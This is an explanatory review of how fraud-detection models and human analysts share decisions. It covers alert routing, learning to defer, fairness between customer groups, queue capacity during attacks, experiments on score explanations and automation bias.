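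At the lowest false positive cost, the model of the analysts was worse than guessing at ranking their chances of being right. DeCCaF still helped in one of the two settings with that cost, possibly because it chose suitable alerts for the fraud model. A team should therefore check how well it can predict its analysts' mistakes before using those predictions to assign work.

With forced shares, this mainly tests who should decide each alert. It provides little evidence about how many alerts should go to people, because analysts always received about 90% of them. In practice, a fraud model can decide as many cases as the organisation allows. The costs also leave out analysts' time, so they can't be used to judge whether nine analysts are worth employing.

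The comparison with rejecting everything is even less informative. The researchers capped each analyst's target cost at 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert when they created the analysts, so human review was bound to look better. The data also included the true outcome of every alert, even those the analysts rejected, which no bank would have.

### Different teams, different results

Alves and colleagues found in their FiFAR study that modelling individual analysts can make results worse. They created 50 artificial analysts and tested ways of assigning work in 300 scenarios with different batch sizes, workloads and absences.

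The simplest method automatically rejected the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next-highest to analysts at random, and accepted the rest. A more complex method predicted each analyst's probability of making each kind of mistake and chose the assignment with the lowest expected cost. The table compares their total costs, again counting a missed fraud as 1. The fraud model alone had a total cost of 918.

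| Analysts available | Random assignment | Assignment by predicted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Strongly influenced by the fraud score | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Influenced by few features | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| More biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 682–714 |

With the mixed team, random assignment was cheaper than the elaborate method in every scenario in the published table. The researchers suggest that the data contained too few frauds to predict the analysts' errors well. The elaborate method did better with analysts whose behaviour was simpler. Real analysts may be harder to predict than any of these groups, so a fraud team should treat random assignment as a serious option and not just a baseline.

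OpenL2D, the successor to this work, generates artificial analysts. Alves, Leitão and colleagues report in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* that their 50 artificial analysts resemble real experts in consistency and rate of agreement. They again found that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the team. The similar rates of agreement are reassuring, but real analysts could agree just as often while making mistakes on quite different cases from the artificial ones.

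Unfamiliar cases also change which method works best. Pearson compared learning to defer with a simpler rule that sent unfamiliar cases to randomly chosen analysts and left the rest to the model. Across 500 scenarios, learning to defer usually did better when the data had little noise and people handled 40% or 50% of alerts. The simpler rule did better about 78% of the time at medium and high noise. An analyst's past decisions on ordinary applications may reveal little about how that person will handle an unfamiliar one. One of Pearson's methods sends unfamiliar cases to the available analyst with the best overall record, without using the detailed predictions.

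*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Three full-time analysts used it for a month, and 89% of alerts proved worthwhile, compared with 61% under the old rules. This is evidence that better alerts save analysts' time, but it doesn't show which analyst should get which alert.

A randomised trial could test that. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) reports one in a neighbouring field. The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts to one of three ways of working and gave each 25 suspicious emails to assess. One group received the emails in random order without AI, while another saw them sorted by an AI system's verdicts, with brief explanations. A fraud team could assign alerts at random on some days and by predicted accuracy on others, then have senior investigators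 check a sample from each.

### The effect on analysts

Targeted assignment also changes which cases each analyst sees. If the system keeps giving Rosa the hardest alerts, her error rate may rise above Tom's even though she is the better analyst. Alves and colleagues warn that this could distort performance reviews. They suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly selected cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide better data for retraining.

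The mix of cases might affect people's judgement too. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) argues that learning to defer tends to send people disproportionately many cases from the rarer class. An analyst who used to find one fraud in every ten alerts might find one in two and begin to expect fraud. The analyst's past error rate would then be a poor guide to future mistakes. Most learning-to-defer methods assume that an analyst's accuracy does not depend on the mix of cases the system sends.

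### Fairness between groups of customers

Routing can reduce unfairness by keeping a group's cases away from a model or analyst that treats that group badly. Madras and colleagues trained their system with a penalty for differences in error rates between groups. But the errors of the whole system have to be checked, because combining two fair decision-makers can produce an unfair result.

*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives a mathematical example of this. A version with four honest bank applicants shows how it happens.

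| Applicant | Model's decision | Analyst's decision | Result of the best routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger applicant 1 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Younger applicant 2 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Older applicant 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Older applicant 2 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The model and the analyst each wrongly reject half of the legitimate applicants in both the younger and older groups. Among younger applicants, they wrongly reject different people, so sending each case to whichever of them would decide it correctly can reduce the false positive rate to zero. The rate stays at 50% for older applicants, however cases are routed, because the model and the analyst wrongly reject the same people.

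Nobody in this example is worse off than before, and routing could equalise the rates only by rejecting a younger applicant unnecessarily. Someone who cares mainly about preventing harm might accept the gap for now, while someone who cares about equal access to banking might not. Either way, the useful remedy is better evidence about older applicants or an analyst who makes different mistakes.

The FiFAR tests measured fairness between older and younger applicants by dividing the lower of the two groups' false positive rates by the higher, so 1 would mean equal treatment. The fraud model alone scored 0.33. With the mixed team, random assignment scored 0.29 to 0.30 and assignment by predicted mistakes scored 0.32 to 0.37. Assignment by predicted mistakes improved fairness slightly and rejected fewer honest applicants, but it also caught less fraud.

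The most biased team scored only 0.19 to 0.26, yet it had the lowest total costs in the table above. An organisation that chose its analysts or its routing method by cost alone would have preferred the team that treated older applicants worst. DeCCaF does not protect against this. Its artificial analysts were all somewhat biased against older applicants, but Alves and colleagues left fairness for later research.

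Medical researchers face a similar gap. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks in medical imaging don't test fairness, deferral and workload together. A bank can start by comparing false positive rates between groups after all routing and human review, which will require random releases or independent checks.

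## What happens when more cases are escalated than people can review?

Escalating a case only helps if an analyst reaches it in time. As a team nears its review capacity, waiting times rise much faster than the number of cases.

A simple queueing model treats a review team as one desk, where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to decide. If the team can decide an average of $\mu$ cases a day and an average of $\lambda$ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is $1/(\mu-\lambda)$ days.

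| Cases arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 98 | 0.5 days | 49 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

If a team can review 100 cases a day, going from 90 to 98 escalated cases a day adds 9% to its work but makes each case take five times as long, on average, to get from escalation to decision. This is because cases arrive unevenly, and a busy team has few quiet periods in which to catch up. If more than 100 cases a day keep arriving, the backlog keeps growing.

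Better shift scheduling can shorten the queue without new staff. Zeimarani and colleagues tested this in their simulation of Pix, where a suspicious payment goes through if nobody reviews it within 30 or 60 minutes. With analysts spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired unreviewed. Matching the same number of analyst hours to the daily pattern of payments cut that to 2%. These figures depend on an assumed review time, typically about six minutes.

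### When an attack fills the queue

A fraud attack raises both the number of alerts and the losses from delay. If alerts rise from 90 to 130 a day for five days while the team still decides 100, about 150 cases will be waiting at the end, and a new one will wait a day and a half. When alerts fall back to 90, the team can decide only ten extra cases a day, so it needs about 15 days to clear the backlog. While cases wait, thieves keep using the accounts they have taken over, often several times within a day.

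A rule that escalates every doubtful case can therefore fail when the organisation needs it most. The Pix simulation compared two rules under a heavy caseload. The fixed rule blocked the payments with the highest scores and sent the next-highest to analysts. The queue-aware rule blocked nothing automatically but raised the score needed to trigger an alert as the queue grew.

| | Fixed rule, 6 analysts | Fixed rule, 3 analysts | Queue-aware rule, 6 analysts | Queue-aware rule, 3 analysts |
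|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that expired unreviewed | 2% | 77% | about 1% | 12% |
| Victims' money stopped before it left | 57% | 24% | 52% | 40% |
| Victims' money lost for good | 12% | 32% | 22% | 31% |

With a full team, the fixed rule lost less money than the queue-aware rule because its automatic blocks took no analyst time. Halving the team removed that advantage. An early result suggested that the queue-aware rule was better with four analysts, but ten new simulations did not confirm it. The team size at which to switch rules is therefore still unknown.

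When fraud rose to five times its usual level, every rule that Zeimarani and colleagues tested stopped only 9% to 16% of the money before it left, even with six analysts. The queue-aware rule had a maximum cut-off of 0.999, and so many payments scored above it that the rule could no longer reduce the number of alerts. More than half of the alerts expired.

### How long can a case wait?

The time available for review varies widely. An instant payment in Europe arrives within ten seconds, as EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026) explains. No analyst can investigate that quickly, so software has to decide whether to send the payment or stop it, and a person can only review it afterwards. Britain's Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let a bank delay a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the payment results from fraud.

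Recovering money later is difficult. In 2025, Brazil's official recovery process returned only 9% of the money in the fraud claims it accepted. Zeimarani and colleagues describe one case in which criminals moved R$863,000 through four layers of transfers in under five hours. The first accounts to receive the money passed it on within two to four minutes.

Extra time doesn't help if nobody acts on a warning. *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports on a $390,000 lawsuit alleging that employees of the US bank PNC missed warning signs in two transactions on consecutive days. If the allegation is true, staff had a day after the first transaction to prevent the second.

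The European Union is close to adopting the Payment Services Regulation. National governments approved it in the Council on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee backed it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), which means October 2028 at the earliest.

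Banks will have to monitor instant transfers in real time. The receiving bank will also have to freeze any payment flagged as suspicious, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. A freeze could give analysts time to review a transfer that would otherwise go through in ten seconds. Banks will also have to refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as bank staff, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police. Missed fraud will then cost banks more, which will make more payments worth reviewing.

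An organisation also has to decide what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. Pix lets the payment through. *SARC* (2026), a design framework for AI agents, instead requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can respond while the action is still reversible.

When payments expire unreviewed, deciding each one by its fraud probability works better than approving or declining them all. In the merchant's review band described earlier, 15% of payments were fraudulent. Approving a fraudulent $100 order cost the merchant $300, and declining an honest one cost $80. If 100 such orders expired unreviewed, approving them all would cost $4,500 and declining them all would cost $6,800. The merchant would do better to approve those with a fraud probability below 21% and decline the rest, which is the same rule it would use if it had no analysts.

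### Escalating less as the queue grows

Each review delays every case behind it, so its true cost includes more than the analyst's time. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive a rule that takes this into account. A case should go to a person only if

$$\text{expected cost of an automatic decision} \ge \text{cost of a review} + \text{cost of the extra delay}.$$

In the earlier example with a perfect analyst, a missed fraud costs $200, a review costs $5, and the merchant reviews payments with a fraud probability between 2.5% and 87.5%. If the delay from each review costs another $10, the range narrows to between 7.5% and 62.5%. If the delay costs $30, no payment is worth reviewing.

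Drift, by contrast, can justify escalating more cases. At a total review cost of $15, a payment with a 5% probability of fraud isn't worth reviewing, because approving it costs $10 on average. If drift has doubled the true probability to 10%, approving it costs $20 on average and a review is worthwhile. Wang and Rachev conclude that, for a given queue length, a team should escalate more cases during drift if drift raises the cost of errors more than the cost of delay. They also assume that the organisation knows when its model has drifted, but a fraud team may not discover this for weeks.

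No rule can make up for a team that is too small. Suppose a bank's limit on errors requires people to review 80 cases a day in normal times and 200 during drift. If drift lasts a tenth of the time, the average is 92 cases a day, and a team that decides 100 can eventually catch up. If drift lasts a fifth of the time, the average is 104, so the bank has to hire more people, accept fewer transactions, exceed its limit on errors or let the backlog keep growing. Even at an average of 92, the queue grows by 100 cases for every day of drift, and the team clears it far too slowly for payments that have to be stopped within the hour.

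In the penalty case described earlier, U.S. Bank capped its money-laundering alerts to match what its staff could review. A cap like this keeps the queue short no matter how much crime goes unexamined.

### Learning while people are busy

In a busy system, escalation also affects what the model can learn, because reviewed cases provide its labels. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied this problem for social media posts. Their system makes three decisions:

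1. When a post arrives, it decides whether to keep or remove the post for now.
2. It decides whether to admit the post to the queue for human review.
3. When a reviewer is free, it chooses which waiting post to schedule next.

For the second decision, let $r$ be the expected harm per hour if software alone decides on this type of post, $\ell$ the number of hours for which people will see the post, and $Q$ the number of similar posts already waiting. The system admits the post if

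$$\beta r\ell \ge Q,$$

where $\beta$ controls how long a queue the system will accept. With one type of post and a lifetime of 100 hours, the recommended $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1. If $r$ is 0.5, the system admits posts as long as no more than five are waiting. For scheduling, it picks the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type, and takes the oldest post.

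Lykouris and Weng compare this with an ideal plan that has the same review capacity but no waiting. They prove that the extra harm per period grows at most with the square root of the longest post lifetime. If posts last four times as long, the guaranteed limit doubles, whereas the extra harm under a fixed cut-off can quadruple in the worst case. The guarantee covers average harm, so a particular post may still not be reviewed in time.

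That guarantee assumes the system already has accurate estimates of how harmful each type of post tends to be. If it has to learn this from reviews, a long queue can prevent that. In one example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The videos arrive after a long queue of text posts has formed, and they matter for a shorter time. A system that always reviews posts from the longer queue will almost certainly never review a video, so it gets no labels for videos and leaves them all up.

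The solution is a separate queue for labels. If the system can't yet determine whether a type of post is harmful on average, it puts one post of that type in this queue, and reviewers take it next. The queue holds only one post at a time, so it doesn't overwhelm reviewers. A fraud team that suspends its random audits during an attack risks making the same mistake as the system that never reviewed a video.

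The guarantees don't transfer directly to fraud. A harmful post does more damage the longer it stays up, whereas a fraudulent instant payment can do all its damage at once. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers are always right and that the harmfulness of each type of post doesn't change, but fraudsters deliberately change their methods.

### Which case should come first?

Suppose four payments are waiting for one analyst, who takes ten minutes to review each and is always right. Any payment not reviewed in time goes through.

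| Payment | Probability of fraud | Amount | Expected loss | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $100 | $90 | 40 |
| B | 30% | $2,000 | $600 | 20 |
| C | 60% | $500 | $300 | 30 |
| D | 20% | $500 | $100 | 10 |

If the analyst takes the highest scores first, B and D expire and the reviews prevent an expected $390 of losses. Taking the largest expected loss first prevents $990, because only D expires. Taking the most urgent payment first prevents the full $1,090.

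Ordering by urgency works well only when the team can keep up. In an attack, dozens of small payments may be about to expire, and an analyst who always takes the most urgent one may never reach B. The team would do better to choose the payments with the largest potential losses that can be reviewed in the time available, then review those in order of urgency. Payment A may not need a review at all, because blocking it automatically could cost less.

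*Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree* (2026) describes how anti-money-laundering teams commonly use scores to decide which accounts to investigate. They can judge the ranking by the share of criminals among the accounts at the top. But about 66% of the accounts in that study's test data had no known status, so nobody could tell how good the ranking was. Ranking cases by the amount of money involved instead may leave small ones waiting indefinitely, even when a small benefit payment matters a great deal to the person waiting for it.

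### Tired analysts

A long queue can also make decisions worse if analysts work longer or take fewer breaks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% by late morning.

Mou and colleagues trained a system to learn how a person's accuracy usually changes over time and to adjust as recent decisions turn out right or wrong. They tested it on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, with simulated experts. For one image annotator whose accuracy fell sharply partway through, the combined accuracy of person and model rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. On hate speech, the gains were about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. The X-ray results also improved, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' decline in accuracy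 to make the methods easier to compare.

Withholding feedback about recent decisions reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points in the main image test, because the usual pattern already explained most of the change. This is encouraging for fraud teams, which can wait months for feedback. A team could have senior investigators check a sample of decisions from each part of a shift and use the results to plan breaks and workloads.

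*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) links a person's accuracy to the number of cases they have already decided. One simulated expert starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and then declines towards 70%. On image datasets, the paper's system did better than methods that assume constant accuracy. The simulation treats every case as equally tiring and doesn't let people recover until the next session, so it can't estimate the benefit of a break during a session.

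Fatigue could narrow the range of payments worth escalating. At the earlier review costs, if an analyst gets 20% of cases wrong, the merchant should send them payments with a fraud probability between 7.7% and 37.5%. If fatigue raises the error rate to 30%, the range shrinks to between 11.2% and 26.1%, and the model should decide the rest.

That advice assumes the model is still reliable. Mou and colleagues let the person's accuracy change but keep the task the same. In a fraud attack, the model may be getting worse while analysts tire, so shifting cases from analysts to the model could replace one poor decision with another. Bringing in rested analysts would be safer.

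## Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

When a case reaches an analyst in time, the analyst still has to notice that the score is wrong. Studies of child protection show that people can do this in real work, though not reliably. There is little evidence from fraud review, and most of it comes from three people.

### Three analysts, tested twice

Those three are professional fraud analysts who took part in two experiments at the online merchant described earlier, using payments from the merchant's review band. In both experiments, the analysts first saw only a payment's details, then the details with the fraud score, and finally both with an explanation of the score.

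Each explanation listed the six features that had influenced the score most, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. Three common methods produced these lists:

- LIME makes thousands of altered copies of a payment, scores them all, and fits a simple formula to the results to see which features matter most for payments like this one.
- SHAP takes the difference between the payment's score and the average score and divides it among the features. A feature's share is its average effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.
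- TreeInterpreter follows the payment through each decision tree and credits each feature with the change in the score at the branches that use it.

These methods often give different reasons for the same score. Jesus and colleagues, who ran the first experiment in 2021, found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations.

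In that first experiment, half the payments were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline. They reviewed 200 payments in each of the first two stages and 300 with each kind of explanation.

| Shown to analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest customers declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
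| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

With the score, the analysts worked faster but were about as accurate as random guessing. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was small enough to be due to chance.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 in a more realistic setting. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts escalate payments, and used 500 payments in each condition. They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed randomly chosen features, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. "Money lost" in the table is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the merchant.

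| Shown to analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest customers declined | Escalated | Money lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
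| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time the score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, still below the 85% that approving every payment would have achieved. The gain came from declining fewer honest customers, while the share of frauds caught hardly changed. Because a missed fraud costs this merchant far more than a lost sale, the money lost did not change significantly. The analysts were still worth having, because approving everything would have lost about 13% of possible revenue, assuming that fraudulent and honest orders were of similar size.

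Fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. The average includes ten minutes for every escalation, which adds about 35 seconds per payment when analysts escalate 5.9% of payments and 13 seconds when they escalate 2.2%. The analysts' own time per payment fell only from about 44 seconds to 38.

Fewer escalations save money if the analysts no longer need help, but these analysts still missed half the frauds. They had also become more confident, saying they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score, compared with 12% without it. A score can therefore make analysts less likely to escalate to an expert, even when it doesn't help them find more fraud.

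### Explanations that reassured but did not help

None of the real explanations measurably improved on the score alone, and the fake ones gave similar results. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts also caught a smaller share of the frauds with every kind of explanation, real or fake. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop of roughly ten percentage points with real explanations could be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that explanations are harmless.

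Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Analysts were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions when they had a real explanation. They recognised that the fake explanations were poor and rated the information much lower, but they escalated fewer payments with them than in any other condition. This is discouraging for teams that rely on analysts to escalate when the machine's output makes no sense.

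In interviews afterwards, one analyst reported ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, and another reported double-checking them. The analysts wanted reasons they could verify against other data and a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. Neither experiment tested those improvements. The analysts also received no feedback during the experiment, whereas in their normal work they learn about some of their mistakes.

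Later work on fraud has added little evidence about real analysts. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used the same task to test whether simulated users could reproduce the 2022 results. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) presents a system that explains its decisions in writing, but it includes no study with analysts. It also warns against treating a written rationale as a sign of a good decision.

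### Why the two experiments disagree

The different fraud rates do not explain why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. If the analysts in 2021 had made mistakes at the same rates on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 77% with the details alone and 72% with the score. The 77% is almost the same as in 2022, but the 72% is ten points lower.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest the artificial sample may have clashed with the analysts' expectations. People who are used to finding fraud in about one payment in seven may decline too few when half the payments are fraudulent. That would help explain why the analysts missed so much fraud in 2021, but not why they missed more once they saw the score. Chance is a plausible explanation for the further misses, since the reported p-value for the fall in accuracy was 0.08, which counted as significant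 because the study used a threshold of 0.10.

The fixed order of the stages makes both experiments harder to interpret. The analysts always practised without the score before they saw it, and explanations came last. In 2022, they approved 72% of payments in the first stage, 81% in the second, and 82% to 86% after that. Seeing the score may have led them to approve more, or they may have got used to the task. In either case, approving more payments would raise accuracy because most payments in the sample were honest.

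The results come from three analysts, the whole team available at this merchant. They can't show how fraud analysts in general would respond, because each person's habits shape a third of the data. The 2022 results held up in statistical models that allowed for differences between the three, but this doesn't make the sample more representative. The 2022 experiment is the better guide to the effect of a score, since it used the real fraud rate and larger samples. Neither experiment found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone.

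### Following a wrong score

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes its two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an analyst approves a thief's payment because its score is low. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong flag, as when an analyst declines an honest customer whose score is high. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a useful system after seeing it err, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

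The merchant's experiments reveal little about automation bias because scores in the review band are mid-range and give analysts no clear recommendation to follow or reject. Experiments in other fields have tested automation bias more directly by giving people wrong advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, AI advice improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led people into errors they would have been unlikely to make on their own. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few to tell. Time pressure seemed to make them more severe, which matters for a fraud team with a long queue.

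*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy questions, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Background knowledge of AI made no significant difference. The cadets' training or selection may explain the gap, but the two groups differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

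People find it harder to resist a system when its fault is a pattern across many decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, and concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

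That result is a problem for laws that rely on human oversight, but it is not surprising. A banker who sees one rejected application can't tell whether the system rejects too many similar applicants. To find out, someone has to compare groups across many decisions.

### When people did catch the errors

The best evidence that people can correct a machine in real work comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. It also labelled the riskiest reports "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave those uninvestigated. The fault fed the model some wrong data, such as zeros in place of real counts, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

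De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported these choices, as the county offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores and only 15% of the other investigated cases.

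The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the system had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides. But not all the investigations of wrongly labelled reports were mistakes, because workers also had to consider what the caller had said, and they investigated about 45% of all reports.

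It probably helped that workers could still see the original records, which contained the correct information, and that they had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well.

Fraud analysts have a harder time catching the model's mistakes than reviewers in Allegheny County, who could find the right facts if they looked. A thief who has taken over a customer's account gives the analyst and the model the same misleading facts, so studying the file more carefully may not help. The analyst needs new information, for example from a call to the customer.

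A randomised trial in another child-protection agency also found that a risk score can help people even if they don't follow it. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five workers who discussed each report and chose which families to investigate. The teams could consult the score for a random part of the sample of 4,681, and did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children concerned, although the teams did not investigate more children overall or more of those with high scores.

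Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led workers to discuss things it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse alone. They used statistical modelling for this estimate because the agency could not let the algorithm make the decisions.

### Are people and models better together?

Across many fields, people working with AI usually do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. After a correction for small samples, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of person and AI by 0.23.

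The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, giving an analyst the last word makes sense for cases that analysts decide better than the model, and may do harm in other cases. The merchant's experiments don't show which cases those are, because the model never decided alone. A fraud team can find out by having the model and the analysts decide the same sample separately, and then checking how well analysts do when they can see the model's score.

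The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI and reports the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, although few of the experiments tested the AI alone.

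In 2024, explanations made no significant difference. In the newer set, people gained more when the AI gave explanations, and also when they and the AI handled separate parts of the task. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them may be responsible, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The finding does not overturn the merchant's results, which concern lists of features, not the written explanations that generative AI can produce.

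### Missing what is rare

People also miss things simply because they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

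In this rare-target effect, or prevalence effect, people who have seen a long run of healthy cells demand stronger evidence before calling a cell cancerous. Fraud reviewers face the same conditions, since only about one in ten alerts in the earlier account-opening example is fraudulent. An analyst who has just cleared twenty honest applicants may be too ready to clear the next one.

*Too Much of the Same* found the opposite effect. In its experiment, 226 people each sorted 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When 90% of the pictures were smooth, participants correctly identified 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% when the two kinds were equally common. They did worse on whichever kind was more common. After a long run of the same answer, they seemed to feel that a change was due and wrongly switched.

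The two results are compatible if people's errors depend on what they expect to see. The students knew how rare cancerous cells were, while the people sorting galaxies had no information about the mix and no feedback. An experienced fraud analyst knows that most alerts are false, so the rare-target effect is the more likely danger. A new analyst, or one whose mix of cases has just changed, might instead start declining honest customers because too many in a row have looked fine. Telling analysts roughly how much fraud to expect should reduce these wrongful declines but could make the rare-target effect worse.

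### Judging before seeing the score

One remedy is to have analysts record a decision before they see the score. *Too Much of the Same* cites an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people gave answers closer to a model's prediction when they were shown it. Britain's benefits department goes further and never shows staff the risk rating.

The merchant's analysts either saw the score from the start or didn't see it at all, so those experiments did not test this procedure. They suggest it would add little time, since analysts took only about six seconds longer without the score, excluding escalations. Analysts would also need a moment to reconsider once the score appeared.

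Recording analysts' decisions before and after they see the score also lets a team measure its effect. Suppose analysts change 80 decisions out of 1,000 after seeing the score, 50 from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. The score has produced a net gain of 20 correct decisions. If the numbers were reversed, the team would do better to hide the score. The comparison should also weigh each change by its cost to the merchant, because missing a fraud is worse for the merchant than declining an honest customer.

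### Showing how uncertain the score is

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying a model's confidence made no significant difference on average. People may not know how to use the number, or may misread it. An analyst at the merchant could take a score of 560 out of 1,000 to mean a 56% chance of fraud, when only 15% of payments in the review band were fraudulent. Because the merchant's cost-based cut-off for refusing a payment is about 21%, this misreading would lead the analyst to refuse a payment they would otherwise approve.

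A better display would give the observed frequency, such as "15 of the last 100 payments with a similar score were fraudulent". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists possible remedies for automation bias, including helping people form accurate expectations of a system's performance. The display should also mark payments unlike those in the training data. Both suggestions are reasonable but still need testing with fraud analysts.

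Analysts can express uncertainty too. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues asked some participants to answer yes or no to whether a cell was cancerous, and others to give the probability that it was. About 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the researchers combined nine people's answers for each image, the yes-or-no group missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and the group that gave probabilities missed far fewer.

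The combined probabilities were still too low, so the researchers corrected them using cells with known answers. If $p$ is the original probability and $f$ the corrected one,

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta.$$

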